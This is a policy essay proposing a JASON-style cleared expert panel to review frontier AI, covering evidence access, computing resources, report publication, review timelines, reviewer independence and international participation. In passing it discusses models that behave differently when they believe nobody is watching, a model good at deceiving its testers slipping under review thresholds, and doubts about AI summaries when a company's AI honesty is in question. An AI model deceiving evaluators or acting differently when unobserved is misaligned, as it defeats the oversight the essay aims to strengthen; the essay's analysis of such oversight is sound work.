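State secrets matter to AI safety mainly because the government knows things about attackers that companies don't. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that knowledge of how hostile groups try to acquire and use dangerous AI will stay classified. A company can measure how much its model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it may not know which groups are trying to make one or which step is holding them up. Intelligence officers may know both but not have seen the model's test results. Reviewers with access to both the intelligence and the test results could estimate the danger better than either side alone.

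The panel would get the government's half of the information through clearances and need to know, as JASON does, but would need a separate arrangement for the companies' half. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what auditors should have access to, including the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how a company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material only to a few members of the team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could read material too sensitive to share at all and summarise it for the auditors, but this is risky if the question is whether that company's AI systems are honest.

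Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that companies now give outsiders this kind of access voluntarily. A law could make it compulsory. The Energy Department must let the nuclear safety board into its facilities and reply to the board's recommendations, although it may reject them. Congress could require developers of the most capable models to do the same for an AI panel. Without a law, the government could make access a condition of its contracts with AI companies, but a company could avoid the condition by giving up the contracts.

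If a report draws on both an intelligence file and a company's test results, the government and the company each have grounds to stop its publication. People who want to read a JASON report have to persuade only the government to release it, but an AI panel's readers might also have to persuade a company. The panel could reduce this problem by putting each kind of evidence in a separate chapter, so that an objection to one chapter would not block the whole report.

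### Computing power and model access

JASON has traditionally worked from briefings, documents and calculations. These would be enough for some AI questions, such as whether a proposed safety argument is logically sound, but they would not show how a model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. To find that out, someone has to run the model many times, preferably in versions the public cannot use, and vary the conditions to see which ones affect its behavior.

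The panel could build its own facilities, but because it would work part-time, the machines would sit idle most of the year. A company would also have to send copies of its most valuable models to another site that spies could break into. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* asks for dedicated high-security computers for an enlarged CAISI, and the Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. Each would make sense for an organisation that tests models every week.

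The panel would do better to design experiments and have others run them, as JASON did in the hafnium case. An AI panel could ask CAISI or an FFRDC to run them, or the company itself if a panel member watched and kept the complete logs. The panel would then need only a few engineers and guaranteed time on other people's computers. The guarantee is the weak point, because a busy laboratory will tend to run an outsider's experiment last unless a contract sets a deadline.

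### Owning and paying for the report

If an agency owned the panel's reports, it could withhold them, as the NNSA withheld the plutonium summary in July 2026. CAISI's recent silence suggests an AI agency would be tempted to do the same. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted version of an audit report and give the full text to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. An AI panel could adopt a similar arrangement, with the full report going to the relevant committees of Congress as well as to the sponsor. The sponsor should have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to propose redactions before the public version appears. The panel should have the right to add a sentence saying whether the redactions change the meaning, as METR did after its visit to OpenAI.

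Some information about a secret test can be public from the start. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or ability at which the government will review a model. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, and an attacker would learn very little.

Money from individual AI companies would compromise the panel. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose collecting industry fees in a common fund and having a federal clearinghouse assign accredited auditors to companies, so that no company chooses or directly pays its own auditor. This is a good way to keep auditors independent, but the fees would be optional, and companies that disliked the results could stop paying.

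Congress could support a panel more cheaply by appropriating its management money for several years at once, plus about $1 million a year for studies the panel chooses itself. At JASON's prices, that would buy four studies a year. Agencies would pay for any others they ordered. No single office could then close the panel by declining to renew a contract, which is how the Pentagon nearly closed JASON in 2019.

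Legal protection has limits, as the Pentagon showed when it requested no money for JASON after Congress had told it to use the group. A statute can preserve a panel but can't make officials interested in its findings. That is why the money for self-chosen studies matters. It would give the members useful work even in a year when no agency wanted their advice.

### Six months, 30 days and seven weeks

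If JASON had been briefed on a question about Google's AI models in mid-April 2026, its members would have studied it for up to six weeks in summer and delivered a report by 1 October, about 170 days after the briefing. The report would soon have been out of date. Google released four models in the seven weeks from about 30 September, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The fourth was Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November. If one of these models had raised a new question in October, JASON would normally have taken it up in spring 2027 and answered it by October 2027.

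The government's early look at a model is much shorter. According to IAPS, a research institute on AI policy, officials get access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. Six weeks of JASON's summer study would not fit into that period, even without the briefings and the writing. Google's four releases were about 16 days apart on average, so if all of them had qualified for a full 30-day review, officials would usually have been reviewing two Google models at once, along with anything other companies had submitted. In June, before those releases, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* already described a shrinking review window.

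JASON also has too few working hours. About 70 people working for six weeks would supply eight person-years of work, and the actual total is lower because not everyone attends throughout. Liu's plan needs 20 to 30 person-years annually just to run the evaluations, or roughly one per model. Finishing one model's evaluations in 30 days would take about a dozen full-time people.

Outside experts can work faster when the question is narrow. JASON's hafnium review took one day, and the cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results needed two weeks. An AI panel could keep five or six members on call for cases like these. Their clearances and non-disclosure agreements should already be in place, because the paperwork could easily take longer than the review.

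The slow form is best for questions whose answers will outlast a particular model.

| Question | Better suited to |
| --- | --- |
| Does a method for detecting deception work, and when would it fail? | Panel |
| Do the government's classified tests measure what officials think they measure? | Panel |
| Why do two groups of experts disagree about the same secret evidence? | Panel |
| How long should a company withhold a dangerous discovery? | Panel, on the technical part |
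| Can a model due out next month find and exploit software flaws? | Standing evaluators |
| Are a company's agents breaking its rules this week? | Standing evaluators |

A rule on disclosure is partly policy, which JASON avoids. But it also depends on technical estimates, such as how soon another group is likely to make the same discovery and how long defenders need to replace a vulnerable system. A panel could supply those estimates and let officials set the rule.

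The rest needs people who are there all the time. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place teams of federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models, much as the government supervises large banks and nuclear plants. It also asks agencies to publish, within six months, a common scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level. According to the federation's announcement of its fellows, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

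Brundage and colleagues explain that periodic reports cannot replace such teams because a company can change a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time, so a correct finding may mislead readers within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of them stops holding. A panel that studied methods would still need to list these conditions, but its findings would probably lapse less often.

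A panel would be most useful as a check on the standing evaluators. Current government tests focus on hacking and critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its testers might never meet the threshold for review. Evaluators have little time to notice this gap in the tests when they run the same ones every month, and the agency that chose the tests has little incentive to look for it.

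### Would the reviewers be independent and competent?

Many of the people best qualified to serve on the panel work for AI companies, used to work for them or own their shares. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were using outside evaluators more, but that many questions remained about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science.

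Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. JASON's preference for tenured professors offers some further protection. But a professor can still own shares in a company, so the panel would need to bar members from studies that could affect their investments.

A total ban on insiders would go too far, because the members from the weapons laboratories strengthened JASON's 1995 panel on nuclear testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would keep people with direct ties to industry off the main committee but allow up to three on each working group. An AI panel could do the same, as long as none of the insiders came from the company under review.

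University scientists might also lack practical knowledge. Few have trained one of the largest models, because only a handful of companies can afford to, and someone who has never done it may not know which logs exist or which results are suspicious. JASON's members build up such knowledge over many summers, but in AI some of it would be out of date before a new member had finished learning it.

A distinguished record in AI research doesn't guarantee knowledge of the dangers either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and concludes that members should have specific expertise in such risks. But the experts who knew the concepts also tended to see more danger. Their knowledge may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about the subject. Choosing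 members mainly for their familiarity with these ideas could therefore leave the panel with few sceptics. It should deliberately recruit some, along with engineers who have recently left AI companies and people from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

### Silence, missing evidence and false comfort

Members of an AI panel would find the Jasons' duty of silence harder to bear if they believed a company was about to release something dangerous. Some good scientists would refuse to join on those terms, and others might leak.

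Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AI project includes a formal channel for dissent, modelled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. The commission has three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, examine each technical disagreement. In the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. Anonymity would be difficult on a JASON-type study team, because its dozen members would have argued with one another all summer. A right to take an unresolved warning to a congressional committee with the necessary clearances would be more useful. The public would still be uninformed, which no panel that reads secrets can entirely avoid.

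A company could also hide evidence from the panel. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out important deception by the company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible and that current practice reaches the lowest at best. A panel set up now might therefore miss something important, and it would have to list in each report the claims it had taken on trust.

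Penalties for concealment would help. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, as part of its rules for AI in defence. Congress could extend that liability to anything a company hides from the panel, and protect employees who speak to the panel. Employees may matter more than penalties, because they are the most likely to tell the panel about a document it doesn't know exists. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, few would do so without legal protection.

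Even a panel that saw everything could do harm if companies or officials used its name as cover. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A cleared panel would have more prestige than most evaluators, and its reasons would be harder to check, so its apparent approval would be more valuable to a company and more misleading if it was wrong. An official has already used JASON's qualified review of Brilliant Pebbles as cover.

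The panel could make it harder to pass off its work as approval by refusing to certify any model or company as safe. It would answer specific questions, publish both questions and answers where possible, and give each answer an expiry date. It should also be free to publicly correct a sponsor that misquotes it, which Jasons can't do when the report is secret. Companies would still boast of having cooperated, and some readers would mistake that for approval.

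### One country's clearances

A panel whose members all needed US clearances would exclude most foreign experts. It would also have little influence on governments that distrust the US government, even if its science was good. This objection is stronger for AI than for plutonium in American warheads, because people in many countries use the same models, and a dangerous one would put people outside the US at risk too.

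The panel could avoid much of this problem by separating company secrets from classified ones. Access to company secrets requires an agreement with the company, which a cryptographer in Singapore or Zurich can sign. An international group could therefore handle questions that depend only on company evidence, such as what OpenAI's agents were trying to do in July. A smaller group with US clearances could handle questions that involve intelligence or weapons data. If the agency that held the classified material agreed, members of the smaller group could tell their colleagues whether it supported or contradicted the conclusion reached without it.

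If the government required clearances to see evidence about dangerous AI behaviour, as the NSA suggested for sensitive cryptography work, the international group would have little left to read.
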